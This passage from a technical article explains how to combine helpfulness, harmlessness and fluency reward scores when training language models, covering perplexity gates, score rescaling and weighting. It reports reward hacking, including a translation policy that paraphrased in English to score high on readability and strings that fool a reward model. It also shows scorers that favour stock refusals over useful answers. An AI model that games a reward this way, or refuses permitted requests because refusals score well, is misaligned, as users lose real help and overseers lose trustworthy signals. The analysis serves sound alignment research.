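where p(token) is the token's overall frequency. Suppose "France" has a probability of 0.1 in some sentence and makes up one in 10,000 tokens overall, while "Zimbabwe" has a probability of 0.001 in the same place and makes up one in a million. Perplexity charges "Zimbabwe" 4.6 nats more. SLOR treats them alike, because the context makes each word 1,000 times likelier than usual. It does nothing about repetition, however, since a repeated word is also much likelier than usual.

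*On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) deals with repetition by dividing the squared share of distinct word pairs by the log-perplexity. A text with a perplexity of 12 and 95% distinct pairs scores 0.36, and a repetitive one with a perplexity of 5 and 50% distinct pairs scores 0.16. But garbled text rarely repeats itself, so a garbled text with response D's perplexity of 180 and no repeated pairs would score 0.19, above the repetitive text. The measure is a reasonable way to compare texts that are already readable, but it does little to screen out unreadable ones.

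### Tokeniser, length and prompt

Perplexity is an average per token, so it depends on how the tokeniser splits the text into tokens. If a response has a total negative log-probability of 40 nats, its perplexity is 7.4 when the tokeniser splits it into 20 tokens and 5.0 when it splits it into 25. Perplexities from models with different tokenisers are therefore not comparable. Even a single model's tokeniser usually splits some languages into many more tokens than others.

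*Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026) uses perplexity to compare fluency across languages and finds that Hindi is the most fluent language in XNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, and English the least. But translators produced the Hindi sentences from English originals, so it is much more likely that the perplexity scale differs between languages than that the translations read more naturally than the originals.

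The text used to train the scoring model also affects perplexity. *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (2022) scored the same human-written informal sentences with two copies of GPT-2. The sentences had a perplexity of 115 under the copy fine-tuned on informal text and 270 under the copy fine-tuned on formal text.

Short texts tend to have higher perplexity, as Wang, Deng and colleagues found, because the model has little context for its predictions. In long texts, a local fault has little effect on the average. Swapping "down" for "sideways" tripled the perplexity of the four-token sentence above, but an equally surprising swap in a 100-token response would raise it by less than 5%. Ten tokens of nonsense that add 5 nats each would raise the perplexity of a 200-token response from 12 to only 15.4. A gate should therefore also check the worst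 stretch of a response, for example the highest perplexity over any 20 consecutive tokens.

The perplexity to expect depends on the prompt, because a request for a poem has many more plausible answers than a request to recite the alphabet. The fairest reference is therefore the perplexity of the base model's own responses to the same prompt, preferably of similar length. Sampling these responses takes extra computation, but only once per prompt because the base model is frozen.

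### Agreement with human fluency ratings

Perplexity matches human ratings better than these failures might suggest, at least for older systems. The table shows how well low perplexity agreed with high fluency ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The values for Upadhyay and colleagues and for *LingGen* (Elgaar and Amiri, 2024), a method for controlling the style of generated text, are rank correlations calculated from their published averages.

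| Study and texts | Compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and Gimpel, restaurant and business reviews | 150 sentences | 0.81 |
| Pang and Gimpel, fiction | 150 sentences | 0.67 |
| *Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer*, informal to formal | 8 systems | 0.96 |
| The same study, formal to informal | 8 systems | 0.65 |
| Upadhyay and colleagues, reviews | 8 systems and human writers | 0.72 |
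| Upadhyay and colleagues, formality | 8 systems and human writers | 0.38 |
| Elgaar and Amiri | 4 systems | −0.40 |

The coefficients are of different types, and several come from very few systems, so only the broad pattern is meaningful. Agreement is high when some of the texts are plainly broken, as the output of early rewriting systems often was. It seems to be lower for informal writing. In the formality study, which used a stricter measure for individual sentences, agreement was 0.52 for text made formal and 0.35 for text made informal. These lower figures are more relevant here because combined scores mostly rank individual responses.

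Lower perplexity doesn't always go with higher fluency ratings, and the exceptions are large. In the formality data of Upadhyay and colleagues, raters gave one system 3.87 out of 5 for fluency although its perplexity was 321, and gave another 3.11 although its perplexity was 89. On reviews, human rewrites had the highest fluency rating, 4.61, with a perplexity of 57.7, while a system with half that perplexity was rated 4.09. The researchers' own model, trained on the token-probability reward, reached a perplexity of 27.9 on the formality task, compared with 91.9 for human rewrites, but raters found the human text more fluent.

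The four systems that Elgaar and Amiri compared show a similar problem. BOLT, which adjusts a model's token probabilities partly to lower perplexity, had the lowest perplexity at 12.0 but also the lowest fluency rating at 3.73. *LingGen* had a perplexity of 15.4 and a fluency rating of 4.60. Four systems are too few to establish a trend, but we would expect this result if perplexity stops being a good guide once a method optimises for it. Most current models write fluently nearly all the time, so the remaining differences in perplexity between their responses probably have more to do with style than with errors.

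### A reward model for fluency

A designer can train a reward model to score fluency directly. Samuel and colleagues did this for Norwegian, starting from NorMistral 11B, a language model trained extensively on Norwegian text. They used the standard Bradley-Terry loss on two kinds of pairs. The first kind pairs a sentence from a language learner's essay with its corrected version, which is marked as the better one. The second pairs a clean Norwegian sentence with a copy machine-translated into English and back, and the original is marked as better. The essay pairs train the model to recognize correct grammar, and the translation pairs train it to detect wording that is correct but unnatural.

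Five native speakers then compared responses from three models. When they agreed on which of two responses was more fluent, the scorer chose the same one 85.5% of the time, about as often as individual annotators matched the consensus (83.2%). But two thirds of the pairs included a response from Mistral Nemo, a multilingual model whose Norwegian was clearly worse than the others'. A scorer could get a good result by doing little more than recognising Mistral Nemo's mistakes, which is easier than telling two fluent responses apart.

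The method should transfer to any language with corrected essays or decent translation programs, but this evidence covers only Norwegian. The researchers also used the scorer only to evaluate models. As a training reward, it could be over-optimised like any other reward model, and a base-model perplexity gate would still be useful alongside it.

Their main experiment suggests that many designers don't need a fluency reward at all. They trained policies with eight judges, none instructed to reward fluency. Some judges wrote poor Norwegian themselves, with fluency scores from 39% to 84%, but every trained policy scored between 92% and 94%. The researchers think the policies probably stayed fluent because each learned only from its own responses, which were fluent from the start. They also used a KL penalty, so the result doesn't show that the policies would stay fluent without one.

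### The five responses with a perplexity penalty

Response D's perplexity is 180, against a median of 12 for the base model, so its excess log-perplexity is ln(180/12) = 2.71 nats. A simple penalty subtracts c points from the raw sum for each nat of excess. The table uses c = 1.5, with and without clipping negative excesses to zero.

| Response | Excess log-perplexity | Raw sum | With clipped penalty | With unclipped penalty |
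|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful but harmful | −0.09 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.63 |
| B, balanced | 0 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| C, a refusal | −0.69 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.54 |
| D, garbled | 2.71 | 6.5 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| E, cautious | −0.18 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.97 |

D leads C by 3.0 points on the raw sums, so with clipping the penalty c must exceed 3.0 / 2.71 = 1.11 points per nat to drop D below C. At c = 1, the garbled text would still win. Without clipping, the refusal gains a bonus of 0.69 for each unit of c, because refusals use stock phrases that the base model predicts easily. At c = 1.5, its lead over the balanced answer grows from 0.2 to 1.24, so a penalty meant only to remove nonsense would make the policy more likely to refuse.

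Penalising departures in both directions, as Pang and Gimpel did, would put B first here, with 3.3 points against 2.46 for C. But this would be an accident, because a correct answer in familiar words, such as a standard safety warning, would lose points in the same way as the refusal.

The right size of penalty also depends on how badly the reward models overrate the garbled text. If a policy produced nonsense with a raw sum of 9.5 and the same perplexity, c would have to be at least 2.2, doubling the penalty on every unusual but apt phrase. A gate avoids this problem. If it discards everything above a perplexity of 60, for example, it rejects D however highly the reward models score it, and the other four keep their raw sums. The designer can set the limit by checking how many good human answers it would reject.

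With D removed, the refusal (C) still scores 0.2 higher than the balanced answer. Both are fluent, so no sensible perplexity term will determine which is better. C leads because of its harmlessness score of 4.5, and the base model's harmlessness scores vary twice as much as its helpfulness scores.

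## Putting the scores on a common scale

In the five-response example, harmlessness was unintentionally given more influence than helpfulness because the two scores were added despite having different zero points and units.

### The arbitrary zero point

Bradley-Terry training doesn't fix a score's zero point. For any number C(x) that depends only on the prompt x, r(x, y) + C(x) fits the training data exactly as well as r(x, y). Two reward models can therefore have different zero points, and the difference between those zero points can vary from prompt to prompt.

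This does not change how a plain sum ranks responses to one prompt, because every response gains the same constant. It can change the rankings that other rules produce. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which tests ensembles of reward models, points out that the minimum or median of several scores is not meaningful if each model has its own C(x). If the garbled text is left out, a rule that ranks the five responses by their lower score picks the balanced answer, with 1.5. Subtracting 5 from every harmlessness score changes no predicted preference, but the same rule then picks the refusal, with −1.0.

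One repair is to fix the zero point during training by minimising

−log sigmoid( r⁺ − r⁻ ) + η · ( r⁺ + r⁻ )²

where r⁺ and r⁻ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses and η is a small positive number. The second term pulls each pair's scores towards opposite sides of zero. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) uses the same loss for a scorer of mathematical reasoning. Zero then marks roughly the midpoint of the training pairs. If both training responses to a prompt were poor, the better one still gets a positive score, so a positive score doesn't mean that a response is acceptable.

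### How the widest spread dominates a sum

Suppose a designer adds K scores with standard deviations σ₁ to σ_K. The variance of the sum is the sum of the variances plus twice the covariance of every pair. If the scores are uncorrelated, the covariances are zero, and score i contributes

share of variance = σᵢ² / ( σ₁² + … + σ_K² )

The base model's helpfulness scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 and its harmlessness scores 2.0, so harmlessness accounts for 80% of their combined variance even when the two are weighted equally. *CorrGRPO* (2026) gives a worked example with three rewards, one of which accounts for 91% of the variance.

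Reward models often score text on different scales. *RewardBench* (2024) recorded many models' scores on the same inputs and found that they rarely had a mean near zero and a standard deviation near one. Some of the models were policies trained with direct preference optimisation, which uses preference pairs without a separate reward model. Their scores are sums of log-probabilities, so they were all large negative numbers.

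Correlation can make the imbalance worse. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive how strongly each score correlates with the sum:

correlation = ( σᵢ² + covariances of score i with the others ) / ( σᵢ · σ_sum )

If helpfulness has a standard deviation of 1, harmlessness has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.5, the covariance is −1 and the sum's variance is 1 + 4 − 2 = 3. Harmlessness then has a correlation of 0.87 with the sum, and helpfulness has a correlation of zero. Picking responses with a high sum would not raise helpfulness on average. If both scores had a standard deviation of 1, each would have a correlation of 0.5 with the sum.

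Ichihara and colleagues saw this imbalance when they trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one score for accuracy and one for readability. A small Llama model started with similar averages, 0.65 for accuracy and 0.67 for readability. Training on the plain sum raised readability to 0.90 and lowered accuracy to 0.60. In one case the model paraphrased the English sentence in English instead of translating it, and scored 0.99 for readability. The researchers attribute the imbalance to the wider spread of the readability scores. When they standardised each score before adding, the averages were 0.66 for accuracy and 0.69 for readability. A language-model judge preferred these translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the plain sum.

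A wide spread is sometimes appropriate, though. In a Bradley-Terry model, a one-point lead means the same chance of winning a comparison, whether the model scores helpfulness, harmlessness or another quality. If people agree more about harm than about help, harmlessness scores should spread more, and equalising the spreads removes that information. But the spread also depends on how closely each model fits its training pairs. People can also agree completely about which response is better without thinking that the difference matters much.

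### Four ways to rescale

| Method | Formula | What it keeps | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract a reference value | r − r_ref(x) | The size of every gap | Only the arbitrary constant, and spreads stay unequal |
| Standardise | (r − μ) / σ | Relative gaps within one scorer | The link between gaps and preference probabilities |
| Take the quantile | Share of reference responses that score lower | The order | The size of every gap |
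| Apply a sigmoid | sigmoid( r − r_ref(x) ) | The order, and gaps near the reference value | Most of each gap far from the reference value |

Wang and colleagues subtract a reference score from each response's score. For harmlessness, the reference is the score of a stock refusal, such as a variation of "I can't answer that". A refusal isn't a good standard for helpfulness, so for that score they draw 64 base-model responses to each prompt and use the estimated 85th percentile of their scores. The sigmoid of the difference is the predicted chance that a judge would prefer the response to one with the reference score.

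The score depends heavily on which response is used as the reference. In the five-response example, the balanced answer has a 73% chance of beating the base model's median response on harmlessness, but only a 5% chance of beating the refusal. Against a response at the 85th percentile, its chance is about 25% if the base model's scores follow a bell curve. Harmlessness scorers often rank refusals first, so few real answers may beat a stock refusal used as the reference.

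**Standardising.** Shifting all of a model's scores or multiplying them by a positive number leaves the standardised scores unchanged. If K standardised scores are uncorrelated, each contributes 1/K of the variance of their sum. However, an outlier can push the other scores close together. If seven responses score between 0 and 1 and an eighth scores 20, the standard deviation is about 6.5, and the standardised scores of the seven are within 0.16 of one another. *Inference-Time Scaling for Joint Audio-Video Generation* (2026) notes the same weakness in min-max scaling, which maps the lowest score in a set to 0 and the highest to 1.

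*InfAlign* (Balashankar, Sun and colleagues, 2024) converts each score to a quantile, the share of base-model responses to the same prompt that score lower, counting ties as half. The quantile lies between 0 and 1 and stays the same under any transformation of the raw scores that preserves their order. The base model's responses are spread evenly over that range, so their quantiles have the same standard deviation, about 0.29, under every reward model.

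The quantiles were estimated from 100 responses per prompt. The error bound implies a 95% chance that all the estimates for a prompt are within 0.14 of the true values, and most will be much closer. Training on the quantiles produced more wins over the base model at a given KL divergence than several existing methods, on both helpfulness and harmlessness. But each run trained for only one of these values, so the results aren't evidence that adding quantiles combines values well.

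Bai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization*, try to keep some information about gaps. They sort the scores for a prompt and replace each gap d between neighbours with

log( 1 + d / (β · s) )

where s is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half) of that reward across the whole batch, and β sets the amount of compression. They place the responses between 0 and 1 in proportion to these gaps, then convert the positions to values on a bell curve. If β · s = 1, a gap of 10 counts 25 times as much as a gap of 0.1, instead of 100 times. The compressed gaps always fill the whole range, however, so trivial differences still become large when all the responses to a prompt are similar.

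They also remove correlations with whitening, which multiplies the list of rescaled scores by the inverse square root of their covariance matrix. For two standardised scores z₁ and z₂ with correlation ρ, the sum after whitening is

( z₁ + z₂ ) / √( 1 + ρ )

When only a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score are combined, the sum of the whitened scores is the ordinary sum times a constant, so whitening can't change how the sum ranks responses to a prompt. It can change the ranking when there are three or more scores.

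A sigmoid limits the effect of extreme scores, but only after the designer subtracts a reference value. With the base model's median as the reference, the harmlessness scores of responses A and C become 0.12 and 0.98. If a prompt's arbitrary constant added 5 to both scores and nobody subtracted it, they would become about 0.97 and 1.00, and the six-point gap between them would almost disappear.

### The sample that sets the scale

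The mean, standard deviation and quantiles come from a sample of responses. Using the responses to the same prompt as that sample removes C(x), but it exaggerates small differences. Suppose four responses to a harmless question score 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.1 for harmlessness. Standardising turns the 0.2-point gap between best and worst, which may be pure noise, into a gap of 2.8. For a dangerous question with scores of −3, 3, 3 and 3, the same calculation turns a six-point gap into one of only 2.3.

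*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) treats each score as true quality plus noise. Dividing by the standard deviation gives every prompt's scores the same variance, even if nearly all of it is noise. With a Bradley-Terry style reward, subtracting the mean without dividing improved both the quality and the variety of the trained model's responses. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) standardises two bonus rewards within each batch and adds 0.000001 to the standard deviation. This constant prevents division by zero but is far too small to keep the division from amplifying noise.

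A standard deviation taken over all prompts is more stable than one taken for each prompt. It should measure variation around each prompt's own mean, because the raw scores also vary with the per-prompt constant C(x). If the scores for responses to one prompt have a standard deviation of 2 and the constants have a standard deviation of 3, the raw scores have a standard deviation of about 3.6. Dividing by 3.6 instead of 2 would nearly halve that scorer's influence.

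Base-model responses are a fixed reference, so a policy's scores rise as it improves. If the current policy's responses set the scale instead, their average score is always zero, however good or bad they become. But a fixed scale goes out of date as the policy changes. With 100 base-model samples, every response that beats them all gets the same quantile of 1, even if some of those responses are better than others.

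Standardised scores have no such ceiling, but each score's share of the total variance drifts during training. Suppose training makes nearly every response harmless, so the standard deviation of harmlessness falls from 2.0 to 0.5 while that of helpfulness stays at 1.0. Dividing by the original standard deviations then leaves harmlessness with 6% of the total variance instead of half. Bai and colleagues track such changes with a running average of the covariances, updated at every training step. With this method, the same response can get different scores at different stages of training, so a designer can't use those scores to measure progress.

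A reasonable default for ranking and evaluation is to subtract the mean score of the base model's responses to the same prompt, then divide by a standard deviation pooled over many prompts. This removes the arbitrary constant without inflating small differences. During training, the designer should also check the current variance shares periodically. Some training algorithms apply their own reward normalisation, which can undo or duplicate this rescaling.

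### Unequal gains between criteria

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, tested whether making scales equal improves rankings. They used rubrics, which are lists of yes-or-no criteria for a response. For each criterion, a judge model gives a score D equal to log p(Yes) − log p(No), and the reward is the average over K criteria. The reward gain of criterion k is

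Δₖ = ( mean D of responses that satisfy k ) − ( mean D of responses that don't )

The influence of a criterion is its weight wₖ times its gain Δₖ. With the small language model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of 9, so equal weights gave the criteria quite unequal influence.

The obvious remedy is to rescale each criterion's scores so that failing responses average 0 and passing ones average 1. The researchers did this with the true labels, which a designer wouldn't normally have. The table shows the percentage of response groups in which every response that satisfied more criteria ranked above every response that satisfied fewer. The last column shows the results for the researchers' own remedy.

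| Judge and dataset | Raw scores | Equal gains | Clipped scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, PointRubric | 75.3 | 70.3 | 77.2 |
| Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | 14.9 | 12.4 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | 84.9 | 79.1 | 85.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 | 37.0 | 22.0 | 42.1 |

Equal gains made the rankings worse in all four cases. To explain this, Fan and colleagues split the reward difference between two responses into three parts:

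Rᵢ − Rⱼ = Δ̄ · (Sᵢ − Sⱼ) / K + G + E

Here S is the number of criteria a response satisfies, Δ̄ is the average gain, G is the effect of unequal gains, and E is the judge's noise. Suppose three criteria have gains of 4, 4 and 10, failing scores are all 0, and there is no noise. Response i satisfies the first two criteria and response j only the third. Satisfying one more criterion gives i an advantage of 6 · 1 / 3 = 2, but G is −2.67, so j scores 0.67 higher overall.

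G can also help the better response. With Mistral-7B on PointRubric, raw scores ranked 99% of pairs correctly when G was positive and 86% when it was negative. Rescaling removes G but also divides each criterion's noise by its gain. A 1-point error becomes 0.1 if the gain is 10 and 2 if the gain is 0.5, so the criteria that the judge can barely assess add the most noise.

The experiment probably exaggerates the damage because the researchers estimated the gains separately for each group of responses. RubricHub-6 has only six responses per group, so some estimates depend on a single passing or failing response. Estimating the gains from many prompts together would make them less erratic.

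Their remedy limits extreme scores without making the gains equal. It pools all the scores for a prompt and splits them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance between the scores and their cluster medians. It then raises any score below the low median to that median and lowers any score above the high median to the high median. In the example above, the medians are 0 and 4, so j's score of 10 becomes 4 and i wins.

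Most of the ranking gains are small. On a separate PointRubric test set, clipping lowered Qwen3.6-27B's result from 81.6% to 81.0%. Clipping only the high scores worked about as well, with 1,004 of 1,964 groups fully correct, compared with 1,007. A sigmoid was less effective because 57% to 94% of its outputs were below 0.02 or above 0.98. Clipping had a larger effect on training. Mistral-7B's score on a writing benchmark rose from 43.3 to 45.8 with raw rewards and to 52.2 with clipped ones, averaged over three runs.

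Clipping every criterion to the same interval makes sense here because a single judge scored them all in the same unit. Scores from separate reward models would need a common scale first. The result on equal gains applies more widely, because standardising a score with a narrow spread enlarges its noise along with its signal. If the spread is narrow because the scorer barely separates good responses from bad, giving it equal influence will make the combined score worse.

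### The five responses after rescaling

The table shows the five responses' scores standardised with the base model's means and standard deviations. It also shows the totals from adding each response's ranks within the five (0 for the lowest, 4 for the highest) and from adding its base-model quantiles, which are calculated assuming the scores follow a bell-shaped distribution.

| Response | Helpfulness, standardised | Harmlessness, standardised | Raw sum | Standardised sum | Sum of ranks | Sum of quantiles |
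|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful but harmful | 2.0 | −1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 3 | 1.14 |
| B, balanced | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 3 | 1.48 |
| C, a refusal | −2.0 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 0 | 4 | 1.00 |
| D, garbled | 2.5 | 1.25 | 6.5 | 3.75 | 7 | 1.89 |
| E, cautious | −0.6 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.3 | 3 | 1.09 |

Standardising the scores moves the refusal from second place to last. Quantiles give the same order as standardising, but ranking the five texts against each other keeps the refusal second. If a perplexity gate removes D first, the other four tie when scored by rank, because their order on harmlessness is the reverse of their order on helpfulness.

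D stays first under every method. It beats B on both scores, so no rescaling that preserves order can put B above D when the scores are added. Real reward models make similar mistakes. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) searched for the strings that a small reward model scored highest as answers to "What is the best thing ever?". The top result scored 9.68 and included "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend!"

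With D removed, B leads, but the harmful answer A, which was last on the raw sum, is now only 0.3 behind. Halving the harmlessness scores reduced the penalty for harm as well as the reward for refusing. B's lead also depends on the reference sample. A would win if the standard deviation of the sample's harmlessness scores were above 2.5 instead of 2.0, and the refusal would win if it were below about 1.07.

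## Adding the scores with weights

The default way to combine standardised scores is a weighted sum:

combined score = w₁ · z₁ + w₂ · z₂ + … + w_K · z_K

Here z₁ to z_K are the scores and w₁ to w_K are the weights, which are usually non-negative and add up to 1. According to *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026), most studies of multi-objective alignment reduce the rewards to a single number, and fixed weights are the simplest method it lists.

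### Weights as exchange rates

The ratio between two weights sets the rate at which one score trades off against the other. If helpfulness has a weight of 0.75 and harmlessness 0.25, a response that gains one point of helpfulness can lose up to three points of harmlessness before its combined score falls. This rate is the same whether the response is dangerous or safe. In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one value can therefore make up for any low score on another.

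The exchange rate is valid only for the scale on which the designer chose it. The base model's harmlessness scores have twice the standard deviation of its helpfulness scores, so equal weights on the standardised scores give raw helpfulness twice the weight of raw harmlessness. Published weights are therefore of little use with different reward models, or even with the same models and a different reference sample. In the five-response example, raising the standard deviation used for harmlessness from 2.0 to 2.5 has the same effect on the ranking as raising the helpfulness weight from 0.50 to 0.56.

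### The example at different weights

The perplexity gate removes the garbled response D, and the other four keep their standardised scores. The weight on helpfulness is w, and the weight on harmlessness is 1 − w.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | w = 0.25 | w = 0.50 | w = 0.57 | w = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful but harmful | 2.0 | −1.0 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 1.25 |
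| B, balanced | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| C, a refusal | −2.0 | 2.0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.28 | −1.00 |
| E, cautious | −0.6 | 0.9 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.05 | −0.23 |

The refusal gets the highest combined score below w = 0.35, the balanced answer between 0.35 and 0.56, and the harmful answer above 0.56. The harmful answer (A) scores 1.2 points higher than the balanced answer (B) on helpfulness but 1.5 points lower on harmlessness. A therefore outscores B only if a point of helpfulness counts for more than 1.25 points of harmlessness, which happens when w / (1 − w) exceeds 1.25, or w exceeds 0.56.

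Raising the weight from 0.50 to 0.57 therefore changes the winner from the balanced answer to the harmful one, and few designers could give a principled reason for choosing 0.50 over 0.57. A sensible precaution is to recalculate the winners for a sample of prompts over a range of weights, then read the responses wherever the winner changes near the chosen weight.

At the limit, A and B have the same combined score, 0.67, although they are very different answers. *ParetoHqD* (2025) points out that such ties can damage training data. If a developer selects examples by combined score, the model may learn from responses that follow conflicting patterns.

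### The effect of a sum on a trained policy

With a KL penalty, the ideal policy is the base model reweighted by the exponential of the reward divided by β. When the reward is a weighted sum, the exponential splits into a product:

π*(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp( w₁r₁(x, y) / β ) · … · exp( w_K r_K(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

Each reward contributes one factor that raises or lowers a response's probability. *On Multi-objective Policy Optimization as a Tool for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the same form for agents that choose actions. *EXACT* (2026) shows that each set of weights has exactly one ideal policy when β is positive, because the objective is then strictly concave.

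The table shows the factors for the four responses with w = 0.50 and β = 0.25, assuming that the base model writes only these responses and is equally likely to write each one.

| Response | Helpfulness factor | Harmlessness factor | Product | Share of the policy's responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, helpful but harmful | 54.6 | 0.14 | 7.4 | 31% |
| B, balanced | 5.0 | 2.7 | 13.5 | 57% |
| C, a refusal | 0.02 | 54.6 | 1.0 | 4% |
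| E, cautious | 0.30 | 6.0 | 1.8 | 8% |

A's harmlessness score makes it about seven times less likely, but its helpfulness score makes it 55 times more likely, so the policy still writes it almost a third of the time. Raising w to 0.57 increases A's share to 51% and lowers B's to 44%. This shift is more gradual than in best-of-n, where the selected response switches completely, but it is still large for such a small change in w.

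The formula depends on the weights only through w/β, so doubling every weight has the same effect as halving β. *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses this relationship to change the effective β after training. At each token, the method adds λ times the trained model's logits (its scores for each possible next token) to 1 − λ times the base model's, which approximates a model trained with a penalty of β/λ. When asked how to make a fake credit card, a 7-billion-parameter model gave instructions at λ = 0, gave a warning at λ = 1, and began to lose coherence at λ = 10. Multiplying all the weights by ten would probably cause a similar loss of coherence.

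A sum of rewards also corresponds to a product of policies. Suppose π₁ to π_K are the ideal policies for each reward alone, all trained with the same β. Each ratio π_k / π₀ is then proportional to exp(r_k / β), and substituting these ratios gives

π* ∝ π₀^(1 − Σw_k) · π₁^(w₁) · … · π_K^(w_K)

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) uses this formula to predict the result of training on a combined reward without doing the training. The method multiplies the specialist models' next-token probabilities in these proportions. For rewards that are weighted sums, it recovered most of the reward gained by ordinary training, and its errors were often about as large as the difference between two training runs. In a mathematics task, for example, it closely matched the accuracy and average response length of models trained on a mixture of correctness and length.

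The prediction is approximate, because real specialists don't reach their ideal policies and multiplying token by token differs from multiplying whole responses. Some training methods also discard the reward's scale. Hamidieh and colleagues found that models trained this way moved about equally far from the base model whatever their reward. For such methods, the ratio between the weights still matters, but the weights' total size has little effect. Most of the language experiments used a model with only 0.6 billion parameters, so the formula may fit larger models better or worse.

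### Choosing weights by hand or by search

A designer who sets weights by hand will probably do better by judging pairs of responses than by thinking about numbers. Preferring B to both A and C, for example, limits w to between 0.35 and 0.56, and a few more pairs from other prompts will narrow the range. If one judgement requires w above 0.6 and another requires it below 0.4, no fixed weight agrees with both. In that case, either a scorer is wrong or the designer's exchange rate changes with the situation.

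Another approach is to try several sets of weights and ask an outside judge, such as a panel of people or a model that isn't among the scorers, which results are best. This takes little compute for best-of-n, because the scores stay the same and only the sums change. With many scorers the search becomes unmanageable, since ten weights in steps of 0.1 allow 92,378 combinations. *ENCORE* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also warns against searching on a benchmark and then reporting results on it, because the weights will have been fitted to that benchmark.

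Each set of weights normally requires a full training run. The token-by-token methods above can preview the results with less computation. Liu and colleagues suggest using theirs to find promising settings and then retraining only with those, because running two models together doubles the time and memory needed to generate each response.

Evenly spaced weights are a poor choice for such a search. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) shows that the trade-off between two objectives usually shifts unevenly as the weight changes. The ideal policy for the four responses, again with β = 0.25, is an example.

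| w | Average helpfulness | Average harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.98 | 1.98 |
| 0.25 | −1.44 | 1.66 |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 0.13 |
| 0.75 | 1.86 | −0.83 |
| 1 | 1.99 | −0.99 |

The policy moves more than half of the total distance between its two extremes as w rises from 0.25 to 0.50. It hardly moves between 0.75 and 1, so a training run at 0.9 would add little. Jiang and colleagues measure the distance from w = 0 and choose weights that divide the total into equal parts. Because they don't know at the start how the distance varies with w, their method alternates between training at the current weights and using the results to choose better ones.

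### Fitting weights to overall preferences

Comparisons of overall quality can also determine the weights. The designer treats the weighted sum as a reward model and minimises the average of

−log sigmoid( Σ w_k · [ r_k(x, chosen) − r_k(x, rejected) ] )

with the scorers frozen. This is logistic regression on the score differences, and with only a few weights to estimate it needs far less data than training a reward model.

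A fitted weight reflects how well a score predicts the recorded choices, which depends on more than how important the value was to the annotators. A noisy harmlessness scorer will get a low weight even if the annotators cared a lot about harm. If 95% of the comparisons involve innocent questions, harmlessness will rarely decide the outcome, and its weight will mostly reflect the innocent ones. If two scorers nearly always agree, the weight can be split between them in almost any proportion, and one of the two weights may even be negative.

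Hamidieh and colleagues fit weights to a target reward instead of to comparisons. They subtract each prompt's average from its scores, which removes the arbitrary constant, and then use ridge regression, a form of least squares with a penalty on large weights. If the target is a weighted sum of the scores and the sample is varied enough, the fit without a penalty recovers the true weights. They also measure how much of the target's variation a fitted combination of their trained policies explains on new responses, and advise training a new policy when this share is low. A designer can apply the same test to reward scores. If the best-fitting weighted sum explains little of the target's variation, adjusting the weights won't help much.

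### A separate set of weights for each prompt

Fixed weights may be too rigid for a general assistant. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) argue that safety should count heavily for prompts that easily lead to unsafe answers and much less for help with mathematics. In ArmoRM, their multi-head reward model, a small gating network reads the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights, one for each head, that add up to 1.

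Most of the heads favoured long answers, and non-negative weights could not cancel this shared bias. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity head's score from each of the others:

adjusted score = r_k − λ_k · r_verbosity

They chose each λ_k so that the adjusted score had zero correlation with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the average tendency to reward length, although a policy could still learn to add particular kinds of padding that score well.

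ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the Bradley-Terry model it started from and 89.3 for a model with 340 billion parameters, more than 40 times its size. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the gating network, because ArmoRM also had the extra heads and the ratings used to train them. Li and colleagues tested gating more directly, using ten safety heads on a different model. Their gating network scored 86.0% on RewardBench's safety tasks, barely above the 85.5% for equal weights. However, all ten heads concerned safety, so there was less reason for the weights to vary between prompts than if the heads had also covered helpfulness and mathematics.

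Prompt-dependent weights may partly compensate for faulty scorers. For example, when a question is innocent, a gating network could reduce the weight of the harmlessness scorers that ranked refusals first even for such questions. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026), which mixes trained models instead of scores, proves that input-dependent mixing weights can reach combinations of rewards that fixed ones can't. But a gating network that reads only the prompt still applies one weighted sum to all the responses to that prompt, so it has the same limits as any other weighted sum when ranking them.

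Zhang and colleagues later added a similar gating network to SMORM. They trained SMORM's attribute heads on about 20,000 rated samples, compared with 585,400 for ArmoRM's.

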